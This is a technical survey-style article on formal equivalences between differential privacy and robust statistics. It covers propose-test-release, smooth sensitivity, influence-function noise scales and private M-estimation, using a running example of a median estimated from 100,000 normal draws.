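# Formal equivalences between differential privacy and robust statistics

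## Two guarantees against changed data

Differential privacy and robust statistics both concern how the result of a calculation changes when part of its data changes. Robust statistics, the older field, aims for estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are bad. John Tukey and Peter Huber began its systematic study in the 1960s, with gross errors, outliers and wrong modelling assumptions in mind. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy in 2006 as a definition of what it means to publish facts about a group of people without exposing any one of them. Although their motives have little in common, both fields limit how far a few records can move an answer, and since 2009 researchers have proved theorems that turn methods from one field into methods for the other.

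To illustrate those theorems, suppose a data holder has 100,000 independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean μ known only to lie between −100 and 100. The holder wants to publish an estimate of μ. If accuracy were the only concern, the average of the draws would be a very good estimate, with a standard error of 1/√100,000, or about 0.003.

### Differential privacy

Two datasets are neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in one record. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, a survey of both fields, gives the standard definition. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets X and X′ and every set S of possible outputs,

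Pr[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities are over the algorithm's own randomness, with the datasets held fixed. The guarantee is called pure differential privacy when δ = 0 and approximate differential privacy when δ > 0.

Suppose the data holder chooses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, an event that has a 10 per cent chance on the true dataset has at most about an 11.05 per cent chance after any one person's number is changed. Anyone who reads the published estimate therefore learns very little about any single record. The δ term allows rare but complete disclosure, since an algorithm that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ, and a blank page otherwise, meets the definition even at ε = 0. Careful users therefore keep δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Here 1/n is 0.00001, ten times δ.

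A deterministic algorithm can meet this definition with δ below 1 only if it gives the same output on every dataset. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time. If the algorithm's outputs on the two datasets differ, the output must change at some step, and the new output then has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on its neighbour, which violates the definition. So a private algorithm that uses its data needs randomness, and the practical question is how much.

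The usual way to make a statistic f private is to add noise scaled to its global sensitivity, the largest change in f over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. The Laplace mechanism publishes f(X) + Z, where Z has density proportional to exp(−|z|/b) and b is the global sensitivity divided by ε. Replacing one record shifts the centre of that density by at most the global sensitivity, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies pure ε-differential privacy. The noise has typical size b and exceeds 3b in magnitude about one time in twenty. For the share of smokers among 100,000 people, the global sensitivity is 0.00001 and the noise at ε = 0.1 is around 0.0001, which is negligible.

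The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, handles answers that are not numbers, or are numbers that added noise would ruin. It gives each candidate answer h a score s(X, h) and outputs h with probability proportional to the weight exp(ε · s(X, h)/(2Δ)), where Δ is the most that one changed record can alter any score. One changed record alters each candidate's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the total weight by at most the same factor, so every probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With a finite set H of candidates, the chosen score falls short of the best one by at most (2Δ/ε)(ln |H| + t), with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). For example, suppose the task is to name the most common of eight blood groups among 100,000 people. If the score is each group's count, Δ is 1, and at ε = 0.1 the chosen group's count is within about 100 of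 the largest count with probability at least 95 per cent. The mechanism is useful for robust estimators because only the score has to be stable when one record changes, while the best answer can change greatly.

### Strong contamination

In robust statistics, under strong contamination with fraction η, an adversary inspects all n clean records and replaces any ηn of them with arbitrary values before the estimator receives the data. Kamath motivates such a model with problems ranging from a curator's mistakes to deliberate data poisoning.

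*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) defines robustness in the form that the conversion theorems use. An estimator is robust at fraction η, with error α and failure probability β, if, with probability at least 1 − β over the clean sample, its estimate is within α of the truth on every dataset that differs from the sample in at most ηn of its n records. Letting η vary gives the estimator's error profile α(η). The breakdown point is the corrupted fraction beyond which the estimator has no error guarantee.

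The sample mean has a breakdown point of zero, because an adversary can move it any distance by changing one record. The median does much better. Suppose the median of the 100,000 numbers is the 50,000th smallest, and the adversary raises the 1,000 lowest values to a billion. The median is now the number that used to be the 51,000th smallest, which for normal data is about 0.025 higher. With 10,000 replaced records the shift is about 0.25, and the adversary gains full control only at 50,000. Sampling error adds to this shift. Kamath states that the median's error is at most a constant times (1/√n + η) for any η below one third, and that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

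### Where the guarantees differ

Privacy has to hold on every dataset, including those that no plausible population would produce. Robustness concerns typical samples from a well-behaved distribution, which an adversary then corrupts. Designers of private estimators therefore tend to prove privacy with no assumptions about the data, and to prove accuracy separately under some assumptions.

The two definitions also measure different things. Robustness measures an estimate's distance from the truth, while privacy requires the output distributions before and after a record is changed to nearly coincide. A program that prints 7 whatever the data is perfectly private, but it is useless as an estimator and not robust. The exact median is robust but not private. Replacing one typical record moves it by perhaps 0.00004, which is negligible for statistical purposes, but an observer who knows the other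 99,999 records may be able to tell which of the two medians was released, because each is an exact answer with no randomness to hide the difference.

The two guarantees also differ in how many changed records they cover. Differential privacy for one changed record implies a weaker guarantee for several, known as group privacy. Under pure privacy, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε) for k changed records (Brown 2026, *Robustness and Privacy*, lecture notes). At ε = 0.1, ten changed records allow a factor of 2.7, and a hundred allow about 22,000, which is almost no restriction. The protection therefore extends to roughly 1/ε records, here ten out of 100,000, whereas robust estimators commonly withstand changes to a constant fraction of the records, here thousands.

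Private algorithms must also be randomized, but the median and most related estimators are deterministic. A deterministic estimator whose output depends on the data cannot be private, however robust it is. Making it private requires adding randomness, and the amount depends on how sensitive the estimator is.

### Why robustness does not settle the noise

If a record may take any value, the Laplace mechanism fails for the median as it does for the mean, because both have infinite global sensitivity. Suppose 50,000 records equal −M and 50,000 equal M, for some huge M. The median, taken as the 50,000th smallest record, is −M. Changing a single record from −M to M moves the median to M. The median's robustness on normal data doesn't help, because global sensitivity is the largest change over all pairs of neighboring datasets, including this one.

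Knowing the range of μ does not make the plan work. The holder can force any output outside [−100, 100] to the nearer end, but the output can still jump from −100 to 100, so the sensitivity remains 200. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2007), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, make the same point for data in any bounded interval, where the median's global sensitivity equals the full width. At ε = 0.1 the Laplace noise would have scale 2,000. Guessing zero would be better, because μ is already known to lie within 100 of it. A limit of this kind does help the mean, provided it applies to the records themselves. If every record lies in a range of width 200, changing one moves the average by at most 0.002.

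Real samples look nothing like a dataset with half its records at each extreme. Local sensitivity reflects this by measuring the largest change in a statistic when one record of the dataset at hand is replaced. Nissim and colleagues show that, for the median, it is the larger of the two gaps between the median and its immediate neighbours in sorted order. Near the centre of 100,000 normal draws, consecutive values lie about 0.000025 apart on average, so the larger gap is typically around 0.00004, which is five million times smaller than 200.

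Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, prove in general that if an adversary changes k records, the new median stays between the values k places below and k places above the old one. In a normal sample, those values are within order k/n of the old median, as long as k/n stays below one third. One changed record therefore moves the median by at most order 1/n. The ordinary robustness bound is weaker because it only places the old and new estimates within order 1/√n of the truth. In the example, it gives 0.004 instead of 0.00004. Iverson and colleagues also show that, in one dimension, no estimator with optimal accuracy can typically move less than order 1/n.

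Noise scaled to local sensitivity would add little error, since its scale would be about 0.0004, a tenth of the median's own sampling error. But the result is not private, because the scale of the noise can reveal the record that the noise is meant to hide. Steinke (2023), in *Beyond Global Sensitivity via Inverse Sensitivity*, gives a three-record example. The datasets (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2) are neighbours, and both have median 2. In the first, changing a 2 to a 1 lowers the median to 1, so the local sensitivity is 1. In the second, no single replacement moves the median, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the method adds no noise. An output of exactly 2 then indicates the second dataset, and any other output indicates the first.

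Adding noise at a scale of 2,000 is private, but adding it at a scale of 0.0004 is not. Conversions from robust to private estimation aim for a scale close to the smaller one while keeping the privacy guarantee.

### Three conversions

The idea goes back to Dwork and Lei's *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009). They observed that robust estimators are an excellent starting point for private ones, because a single record already has little influence on them when the data are well behaved. For other datasets, they devised propose-test-release, which privately checks whether a small amount of noise is enough to protect privacy and declines to answer if the check fails.

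In 2023 Asi and colleagues, and independently Samuel Hopkins, Gautam Kamath, Mahbod Majid and Shyam Narayanan, gave a general procedure for converting any robust estimator with a bounded output range into a purely private one whose error is larger by only a constant factor. The original estimator must withstand a corrupted fraction of roughly 1/(nε) times the output dimension and some logarithmic factors. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) builds on this procedure and lists earlier uses in linear regression and in estimating normal distributions and the parameters of random graphs.

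By group privacy, an accurate private estimator is, without modification, robust to about 1/ε changed records, and its failure probability increases by only a constant factor. Robustness to changes in a constant fraction of the records is harder to get this way, and Brown's proof establishes it only for private algorithms that almost never fail.

One can also compare the two problems without starting from a particular algorithm, by asking whether the smallest error that any private estimator can achieve matches the smallest error that any robust estimator can achieve, at corresponding values of ε and η. For estimating a single number, Asi and colleagues prove that the two errors agree up to a constant factor when η is of order log(n)/(nε), under mild technical conditions. The word "equivalence" best fits this result, though the constant factors can matter a good deal.

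Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study the problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample. Earlier results show that private and robust testing are equivalent for this problem, up to constant factors in ε, η and the number of records. Yet the number of records needed for robust testing can jump by a polynomial factor when η rises by a vanishing fraction of itself, while the number needed for private testing never jumps in this way as ε changes. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that these facts are compatible by tracking exactly how each conversion changes the parameters. One complication is that a corrupted fraction η corresponds to an ε of about 1/(ηn), so collecting more data at a fixed η means comparing with an increasingly strict privacy requirement.

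## Testing a noise scale before releasing a robust estimate

Noise scaled to local sensitivity leaks information because the data holder computes the scale from the data. In Dwork and Lei's propose-test-release, the holder instead chooses a scale first, then runs a private test of whether it is large enough for the data. For an estimator f and a dataset X, the procedure has four steps.

1. Propose a bound b on the local sensitivity of f, either without looking at the data or from an earlier private calculation.
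2. Compute D(X), the smallest number of records that someone would have to replace to reach a dataset whose local sensitivity exceeds b.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to D(X). If the noisy count is at most ln(1/δ)/ε, output "No Reply" and stop.
4. Otherwise publish f(X) plus fresh Laplace noise of scale b/ε.

*Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) gives the distance in step 2 as the general recipe for the test. This distance, D, has a global sensitivity of 1 even when f is unstable, because replacing one record changes X's distance to any other dataset by at most 1.

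### Why the output is private

Because D has global sensitivity 1, the noise added in step 3 makes the count ε-private. The decision to answer or refuse is therefore ε-private too.

Suppose D(X) is at least 1. Then the local sensitivity of X is at most b, so f(X) and f(X′) differ by at most b. Laplace noise of scale b/ε limits the change in the probability of any set of published values to a factor e^ε, and the decision to answer contributes another e^ε. Now suppose D(X) = 0. One record can move f by more than b, and the noise in step 4 may be far too small. But the holder answers only if the noise on the count exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε, which happens with probability δ/2. Either way,

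Pr[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[A(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

The procedure is therefore (2ε, δ)-private on every dataset, with no assumption about where the data came from.

At ε = 0.1, cutting δ a thousandfold raises the threshold by only 69 records, but no useful test allows δ to be zero. Under pure privacy, an event with probability zero on one dataset has probability zero on all its neighbours and so, one record at a time, on every dataset. A test that always refused datasets on which one record moves f by much more than b would therefore refuse every dataset. A useful test must sometimes pass such a dataset, and noise of scale b/ε does not hide a move of that size.

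### The median of 100,000 draws

In the running example ln(1/δ) is 13.8, so at ε = 0.1 the threshold is about 138 records. The holder needs a b large enough that D(X) exceeds this threshold.

Nissim and colleagues work out how quickly the median's local sensitivity can grow. Replacing k records beside the median with extreme values can leave the median at the edge of an empty stretch as wide as k + 1 of the original gaps. Those gaps average 0.000025, so 138 replacements open a stretch of about 0.0035. That is the smallest workable b, and it gives the published median noise of scale 0.035. Noise in the count would cause frequent refusals at that boundary, so a slightly larger b is better. With b = 0.005, refusals are rare and the noise scale is 0.05.

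This noise scale is far smaller than the 2,000 that global sensitivity requires, and it does not depend on the known range of μ. It is still about nine times the median's sampling error of 0.004. The test and the release each use 0.1 of the privacy budget, for a total of 0.2. To keep the total at 0.1, the holder must run each step at 0.05. The threshold and b then both double, and the noise scale rises fourfold to 0.14.

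The fourfold rise comes from the formula for the noise. The normal density at its centre is about 0.4, so b is roughly ln(1/δ)/(0.4εn) and the noise scale is roughly ln(1/δ)/(0.4ε²n). An optimal private estimator adds error of only about 1/(εn). The release has to hide the movement caused by one record, but b has to cover the movement caused by ln(1/δ)/ε records, because the holder cannot trust a smaller noisy count. This adds a factor of 1/ε and the logarithm to the noise scale. With each step at ε = 0.1, the noise scale falls below the sampling error only when n passes about 7.6 million.

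Robustness matters here for accuracy, not privacy. The sample mean of unbounded records has infinite local sensitivity on every dataset, so D(X) is zero for any b. The procedure is still private, but it almost always refuses to release an estimate.

### Dwork and Lei's estimators

Choosing b = 0.0035 relied on knowing that the variance is 1. Dwork and Lei do not assume this, so their basic algorithm privately estimates the spread of the data with the interquartile range, the distance between the values one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. The right size for an additive error depends on the units, which are unknown, so they take the logarithm of the range, to base 1 + 1/ln n, and cut the line into bins of width 1. The test finds the smallest number of records that would have to change to move the logarithm out of its bin. If the noisy count exceeds (ln n)² + 1, the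 algorithm publishes the range multiplied by (1 + 1/ln n)^z, where z is Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. A stable range can fail the test if its logarithm is near the edge of a bin, so after a failure the algorithm repeats the test with the bins shifted by half a width.

With 100,000 draws from a normal distribution, the threshold is about 134 records. Moving the estimate out of the better placed of the two bins takes changes to around 900 records, so the test passes easily. The released estimate is still imprecise. Each unit of the noise z changes it by almost 9 per cent, so at ε = 0.1 a typical z of 10 makes it wrong by a factor of 2.3. Dwork and Lei prove that the algorithm is (3ε, n^(−ε ln n))-differentially private. They also prove that, if the distribution has positive density at both quartiles, the probability that the algorithm refuses to answer tends to zero and the estimate converges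 to the true interquartile range as n grows. Convergence is slow, with a typical relative error that shrinks only as 1/(ε ln n).

Dwork and Lei's median algorithm takes this private range s and uses bins of width s/n^(1/3). It also requires positive density at the median, and it uses 6ε of the privacy budget. In the running example, an accurate s would give bins of width 0.029 and noise of scale 0.29, about eight times the 0.035 above. But the holder doesn't need to know the range or variance of the data, and Dwork and Lei describe it as the first private median algorithm for data of unknown range.

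The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the records at each end and averages the rest. One record can move that average by roughly the width of the retained region divided by the number of records in it. The algorithm estimates this width privately, multiplies the estimate by n^κ for a small κ > 0 so that it is very unlikely to be too low, and scales the noise to the result. The data distribution must have positive density at the two cut points. The noise is of order n^(−1+κ).

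For linear regression with p coefficients, Dwork and Lei give two methods. One, the short cut, splits the records at random into groups of p, solves each group exactly for the p coefficients, and runs the private median on each coefficient's estimates across the groups. Changing one record affects only one group, so it alters one of the estimates that each median uses. The privacy parameter for the whole procedure is 6pε.

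The other method minimises the sum of |y − xᵀβ|/‖x‖ over the records, where β is the vector of coefficients. Dividing by ‖x‖ caps each record's pull at 1, however extreme its x. The number of records needed to make a given β the minimiser is the length of the shortest subgradient at β (the slope of the objective, generalised to points where it has corners), rounded up, so the test can be computed. The analysis assumes that the errors are independent of x and symmetric about zero, that the expected objective is smooth, and that the values of x do not all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. With n records and p coefficients, the privacy loss parameter is (2^p + 3p + 1)ε, which is 11ε for two coefficients and 1,055ε for ten, and the running time grows as n^(p+1). Both make the method impractical beyond a few coefficients.

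"No Reply" is a private output, so the holder can publish it. Dwork and Lei argue that refusing loses little, because an interquartile range that would double if one record were deleted is not very informative about the dataset as a whole. This argument is reasonable for a single statistic, but a refusal can also mean that b was too small or that the noise added to the count happened to cause it, and the analyst cannot tell which. Retrying also uses more of the privacy budget, since in Dwork and Lei's accounting each refused attempt uses ε and a successful one uses 2ε.

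### A test without bins

Avella-Medina and Brunel (2020), in *Propose, Test, Release*, use a test without bins. It finds the smallest number of records that must change to move the estimate itself by more than b. They relate this number to the breakdown point, which concerns unlimited movement rather than a finite movement b. For Laplace noise, the test's threshold is 1 + ln(2/δ)/ε, or 146 records in the running example. For the median, they compute the count in O(n log n) time.

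They prove that the private median's error is at most the usual sampling term, of order 1/√n, plus a term of order 1/(ε²n). The bound requires the density near the median to be at least a known constant, but it doesn't require a known range for the median. They note that the second term is larger by a factor of 1/ε than in the best known bound, which assumes a bounded range for the mean. They leave open whether the extra factor is necessary without that assumption.

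The theorem's constants keep the proof simple but are poorly suited to small samples. With the suggested density bound for normal data, a 90 per cent guarantee and Gaussian noise, the theorem sets b to about 0.12 in the running example, and the noise added to the published median then has a standard deviation of about 6. A data holder who knows the shape of the distribution can do far better by choosing b directly.

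When the local sensitivity is zero over a wide enough neighbourhood, the holder can also propose b = 0 and, if the test passes, release the exact answer. *Differentially private testing for relevant dependencies in high dimensions* (2025) uses this idea to select the variables with the most extreme statistics. If a clear gap separates these variables from the rest, changing one record does not change which variables are selected. *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter* (2025) generalises the scheme further. The test can be any private statistic that reliably detects "good" samples, and the release can use any mechanism that is private on those samples.

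### Smooth sensitivity

Two years before Dwork and Lei, Nissim and colleagues had reached a similar conversion that never refuses. They let the noise depend on the data, but only through a quantity that changes slowly from one dataset to its neighbours. The smooth sensitivity of f at X is

S(X) = max over all datasets Y of LS(Y) · e^(−λd(X,Y)),

where LS is local sensitivity, d counts the records in which X and Y differ, and λ sets how fast distant datasets stop mattering. Moving to a neighbour changes every d by at most 1, so S changes by at most a factor e^λ. With λ = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)), Laplace noise of scale 2S(X)/ε gives (ε, δ)-privacy.

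In the running example, λ is about 0.0034. Local sensitivity at distance k grows like (k + 1) × 0.000025 while its weight decays, and their product peaks about 290 records away. This gives S of about 0.0027 and a noise scale of about 0.054 for a total privacy loss of 0.1. Propose-test-release needs a noise scale of 0.14 for the same total privacy loss. The noise in both methods grows as ln(1/δ)/(ε²n), because both have to account for datasets a few hundred records away to protect one record. Asi and colleagues avoid this extra noise by scoring each candidate answer according to how many records would have to change to produce it.

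Smooth sensitivity can also give pure privacy, which propose-test-release cannot. Pure privacy requires noise with heavy tails, with density proportional to 1/(1 + |z|^γ) for some γ > 1, because a thinner-tailed density changes by an unbounded factor when its scale changes slightly. Wang's *Lecture 15 Propose-Test-Release* presents a compromise by Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke, which multiplies Laplace noise by the exponential of a normal variable. The resulting tails shrink faster than any power of 1/|z|, and the noise satisfies concentrated differential privacy, which is weaker than pure privacy but stronger than approximate privacy.

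The drawback is that records must lie in a bounded range. Avella-Medina and Brunel note that the median's smooth sensitivity is infinite on unbounded data, and Dwork and Lei object that a single exponentially large outlier can cause exponentially large noise. This makes no practical difference in the running example, where the range would have to exceed 10^70 before it affected the noise. Computation is a more serious obstacle. Nissim and colleagues compute S for the median in O(n log n) time, but computing it is NP-hard for some functions, and each new statistic needs its own analysis. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026) is a recent example of such an analysis, and it assumes that incomes lie in a fixed interval.

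### Private regression on small samples

Alabi, McMillan and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Simple Linear Regression*, tested whether robust estimators help in practice on small datasets. They focused on the Theil–Sen estimator, which draws a line through every pair of points and takes the median of the resulting predictions. They made the median private with the exponential mechanism, a widened variant of it, or smooth sensitivity. They compared these versions with private gradient descent and with least squares computed from noisy summary statistics. None of the methods used propose-test-release, so the comparison can inform the choice of a robust estimator but doesn't evaluate the test.

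The main dataset simulated the records behind the Opportunity Atlas, a tool that predicts children's adult incomes from their parents' incomes by neighbourhood. It had 219,594 records for Illinois, in 3,108 census tracts of 30 to 400 people each. Theil–Sen with the exponential mechanism did best overall, and in many tracts it was more accurate than the Atlas's own noise method, which has no formal privacy guarantee. But ε was 16, to match the real release, and Alabi and colleagues do not recommend so large a value (e^16 is almost nine million). They also tuned the algorithms' settings on this data without counting the tuning towards the privacy loss.

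A stock-exchange dataset with 250 records and ε = 2 is better evidence. There, the same method added less error than the regression's ordinary standard error. On synthetic data, with ε from 0.01 to 10 and between 31 and 15,848 records, the best choice of method depended mainly on ε × n × the variance of x. Noisy least squares was the best choice once that product passed 400 and the responses were fairly noisy. With ε = 1 and the widest spread of x tested, that threshold corresponds to about 5,000 records.

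If the data are so clean that all the pairwise predictions coincide, the exponential mechanism spreads its output evenly over the whole permitted range, even though the median is extremely stable. The widened variant fixes this by giving the maximum score to every value within a small distance of the median. In the 2020 version of the paper, Alabi and colleagues add that the method can also perform poorly when ε is well below 1 and the permitted range is very wide.

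## Setting the noise from an estimator's influence function

Propose-test-release and smooth sensitivity both need a separate analysis for each statistic, because someone has to work out how far it can move on datasets some distance from the one at hand. Robust statistics already has a general measure of movement, the influence function, which Frank Hampel described in 1974. Let T(F) be an estimator's value on a whole population F, and T(F_n) its value on a sample of n records. The influence of a point z is

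IF(z; T, F) = lim as t → 0 of [T((1 − t)F + tΔ_z) − T(F)] / t,

where Δ_z puts all its mass at z. This is the effect of a little contamination at z, per unit of contaminating mass. The gross-error sensitivity γ(T, F) is the largest size of this influence over all z.

For the mean, the contaminated population has mean (1 − t)μ + tz, so the influence is z − μ. This is unbounded in z, so γ is infinite. Adding a small mass t above the median moves the median past a further share t/2 of the population, so the median's influence has size 1/(2f), where f is the density at the median. For normal data with variance 1, γ is about 1.25.

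Huber's estimator lies between the mean and the median. It solves Σψ(x_i − θ) = 0 for θ, where ψ(r) equals r for r between −c and c, and stays at −c or c beyond. The influence of z is ψ(z − θ) divided by the share of the population within c of θ, so it grows in proportion to the distance of z from θ, up to a cap. With the usual c = 1.345, that share is 82 per cent on normal data and γ is 1.345/0.821, or 1.64. The estimator moves closer to the median as c decreases and closer to the mean as c increases. At c = 1.345, its standard error on clean normal data is under 3 per cent larger than the mean's, while the median's is 25 per cent larger.

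### Why γ/n is not yet a noise scale

Each record has weight 1/n, so to first order, replacing x with x′ moves the estimate by [IF(x′) − IF(x)]/n. This change is at most about γ/n if x was near the centre, and never more than 2γ/n. For Huber's estimator on the 100,000 draws, these limits are 0.000016 and 0.000033. Noise of scale γ/(εn) therefore seems a natural choice.

The influence function is a limit taken at one distribution, but privacy has to hold on every dataset of n records. After 138 records are changed to leave a gap beside the median, changing one more can move it by about 140 times the predicted 2γ/n. Huber's estimator is much more stable because one record's effect depends on the share of records within c of the estimate, and 138 changes hardly alter a share of 82 per cent. A γ computed from the sample can also leak information about the data.

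### Chaudhuri and Hsu's bounds

Chaudhuri and Hsu (2012), in *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, proved that γ limits how accurate any private estimator can be. If ε is below about 0.35 and δ is below ε/23, then for every population F, an (ε, δ)-private estimator of T has expected error at least (ρ/16) · γ_ρ(T, F), either on F or on some distribution G within total variation distance ρ of F, where ρ = ⌈ln 2/(2ε)⌉/n. Here γ_ρ is the gross-error sensitivity with t fixed at ρ instead of shrinking to zero. The bound has to allow for G because an algorithm that always outputs T(F) makes no error on F.

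The proof builds G by mixing F with a point mass of weight ρ at the most influential point. Replacing each record in a sample from F by that point with probability ρ gives a sample from G. At least half the time, the two samples differ in at most ρn records, which is four in the running example. Group privacy over so few records keeps the two output distributions within a factor of 2, apart from a small δ term. Since T(F) and T(G) are ργ_ρ apart, the algorithm cannot be close to T(F) on the first sample and to T(G) on the second.

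For the mean of records that lie in an interval of width a, γ_ρ is at least a/2. The privacy error is then of order a/(εn), which exceeds the sampling error until n is of order a²/(ε² × variance), or around four million records when a = 200.

A finite γ does not guarantee an accurate private estimator. If T can take any value in an interval of length R, every pure private estimator has an expected error of at least R/(4(2 + e^(εn))) on some distribution. This lower bound is negligible when R is 200 and εn is 10,000, but no pure private estimator has a uniform error bound when R is infinite.

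For the upper bound, Chaudhuri and Hsu add Laplace noise scaled to smooth sensitivity. With probability at least 1 − 2β, the noise adds an error of at most

(2 ln(1/β)/ε) · max{2Γ_n/n, R · exp(−ε√(n ln(2/β)) / (74 ln(1/δ)))},

where Γ_n is the largest gross-error sensitivity, at scale 1/n, among distributions within order 1/√n of F. When Γ_n is close to γ, the first term matches the lower bound up to constants. The second term is the trouble. In the running example with β = 0.05 it is about 190, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful, and the first term takes over only beyond 20 billion records.

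Chaudhuri and Hsu also apply the theorem to the median of uniform data. They take Γ_n over uniform distributions only and get a privacy error of order 1/(εn). Smooth sensitivity also accounts for datasets with a gap at the median, and a direct calculation gives an error of order 1/(ε²n).

Their other method works far better in one dimension. It applies to M-estimators such as Huber's, which solve Σψ(x_i, θ) = 0, when ψ is monotone in θ and |ψ| ≤ K for some K. The data holder draws θ from the known range with density proportional to exp(−ε|Σψ(x_i, θ)|/(4K)). Replacing a record changes the sum by at most 2K on any dataset, so this is an exponential mechanism with pure ε-privacy and no conditions on the data. (The published formula has 2K instead of 4K, which gives 2ε when a record is replaced.) For Huber's estimator in the running example, the output very nearly follows a Laplace distribution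 centered at the estimate, with scale 4γ/(εn), or 0.00066, which is a fifth of the sampling error.

### Avella-Medina's formula

Regression has several parameters, and drawing from such a density becomes harder. Avella-Medina (2018), in *Privacy-Preserving Parametric Inference*, instead adds normal noise directly to the estimate:

A(X) = T(F_n) + γ(T, F_n) · [5√(2 ln n · ln(2/δ)) / (εn)] · Z,

where Z is a vector of independent standard normals and γ is computed at the sample. For Huber's estimator, γ(T, F_n) is c divided by the share of records within c of the estimate. In the running example the bracket is 0.0091, and with γ = 1.64 the noise has standard deviation 0.015. This is nearly five times the sampling error, though well below the scales of 0.054 and 0.14 that the median needed under smooth sensitivity and propose-test-release. It falls below the sampling error at about 2.7 million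 records.

The formula is Nissim and colleagues' normal-noise mechanism with √(ln n) · γ/n in place of the smooth sensitivity. Avella-Medina justifies this replacement with two lemmas. One bounds smooth sensitivity by 2Γ_n/n, apart from a term that decays exponentially in √n. The other bounds Γ_n by 2γ(T, F_n) plus a remainder of order 1/√n. Together they allow the smooth sensitivity to be about 4γ/n, and √(ln n) · γ/n exceeds that only when n is above e^16, or 8.9 million. The theorem's stated minimum sample size omits this requirement. The omission does not matter on a typical normal sample, where the smooth sensitivity of Huber's estimator is close to 2γ/n and √(ln n) is 3.4.

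The theorem also assumes three conditions:

- ψ and its derivative are bounded, by K and L.
- On every permitted dataset, the average slope of ψ at the estimate is at least some b > 0.
- That average slope changes smoothly, by at most a constant C₁ times the distance between two datasets and C₂ times a shift in θ.

Huber's estimator meets the first condition with K = 1.345 and L = 1. It fails the second if records may lie anywhere in [−100, 100], because the average slope is the share of records within c of the estimate, which can be zero. With 49,999 records at −100 and 50,001 at 100, the estimate is 98.66 and the formula adds noise of 0.025. Moving two records from 100 to −100 changes the estimate to −98.66 but leaves the noise level the same, so anyone who sees the output can tell the datasets apart.

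The third condition fails because ψ has a corner at c. Suppose the window around the estimate holds 80 per cent of the records, with 10,000 of them just inside its upper edge. Replacing one high record with a low one lowers the estimate by 0.00004, which puts all 10,000 outside the window and raises the noise scale by a seventh. At ε = 0.1, δ must be at least about 0.04 to allow for that increase. The noise of 0.015 is ample to hide a record in a normal sample, but it does not come with a proof of (0.1, 0.000001)-privacy.

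Avella-Medina suggests refusing to answer when the slope condition fails, or adding a small quadratic penalty so that b is at least 1/n. The penalty is costly because part of the minimum sample size is

[1 + (4/ε)(p + 2 ln(2/δ)) ln(B/b)]² / (C² m ln(2/δ)),

where p counts parameters, m is the dimension of a record, B is the largest eigenvalue of the average slope matrix at the sample (here just the average slope), and C is a free constant. With b = 1/100,000 and the simplest choice of C in the paper's appendix, this is about 185 million records. A larger C reduces it but raises another requirement, which depends on K, L, C₁ and C₂.

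The method's accuracy is easier to defend. On 286,537 unfiltered house sales from the San Francisco Bay Area, least squares gave an estimate of 50 cents for an extra square foot, against 209 dollars after filtering out extreme prices and sizes. The robust fit gave 229 dollars on the unfiltered data and 216 on the filtered data. At ε = 0.1, the private version's typical error on the unfiltered data was about 6 per cent of the robust coefficient. Accuracy on unfiltered data matters because an analyst who cannot see the data cannot clean it first. However, the regression used Huber's loss, so the same doubts about the privacy proof apply.

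### Private estimators with unbounded influence

Bounding an estimator's influence function is one way to make it private, but the bound can grow without limit as the sample size n increases. Avella-Medina shows this for maximum likelihood by capping each record's contribution to the estimating equation at c and letting c grow with n. For a normal mean, this gives Huber's estimator with threshold c. If c grows more slowly than ε√n/ln n, the added noise becomes negligible relative to the sampling error, and the private estimator is asymptotically as accurate as the sample mean.

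The estimator meanwhile loses its robustness. With c = ln n, placing 1 per cent of the records far above the rest moves the estimate by 0.12 when n is 100,000 and by 0.16 when n is ten million. With c fixed at 1.345, the shift stays below 0.02. The influence is still finite at any given n, so the example concerns a sequence of estimators, and whether each one is private depends on the theorem's conditions. The influence cannot grow arbitrarily fast, because by a multivariate version of Chaudhuri and Hsu's lower bound, the error of a private estimator no longer shrinks with more data once γ grows as fast as εn.

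### Perturbing the optimisation

Later work mostly adds the noise while fitting the estimator, where a bounded ψ bounds the sensitivity on every dataset. Avella Medina, Bradshaw and Loh (2021), in *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization*, object that the earlier method's minimum sample size depends on quantities that are hard to assess. They run gradient descent on all the records and add normal noise at each step. Replacing a record changes the average of ψ by at most 2K/n, so privacy holds at every sample size, and the slope of ψ affects only how fast the steps converge. Because ψ is bounded, they don't need to clip gradients.

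The error depends on the starting point. In the running example, a step of size 1 moves the estimate by at most 1.345. If the true mean is near 100, starting from zero takes about 85 steps, and splitting the privacy budget over them leaves an error of about 0.009. From a start within 1 of the true mean, ten steps are enough, and the error is about 0.003, the same as the sampling error. A noisy version of Newton's method, which also perturbs the second derivatives, helps most when the start is far away. According to *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter*, gradient methods still do not appear to adapt to the stability of the particular dataset.

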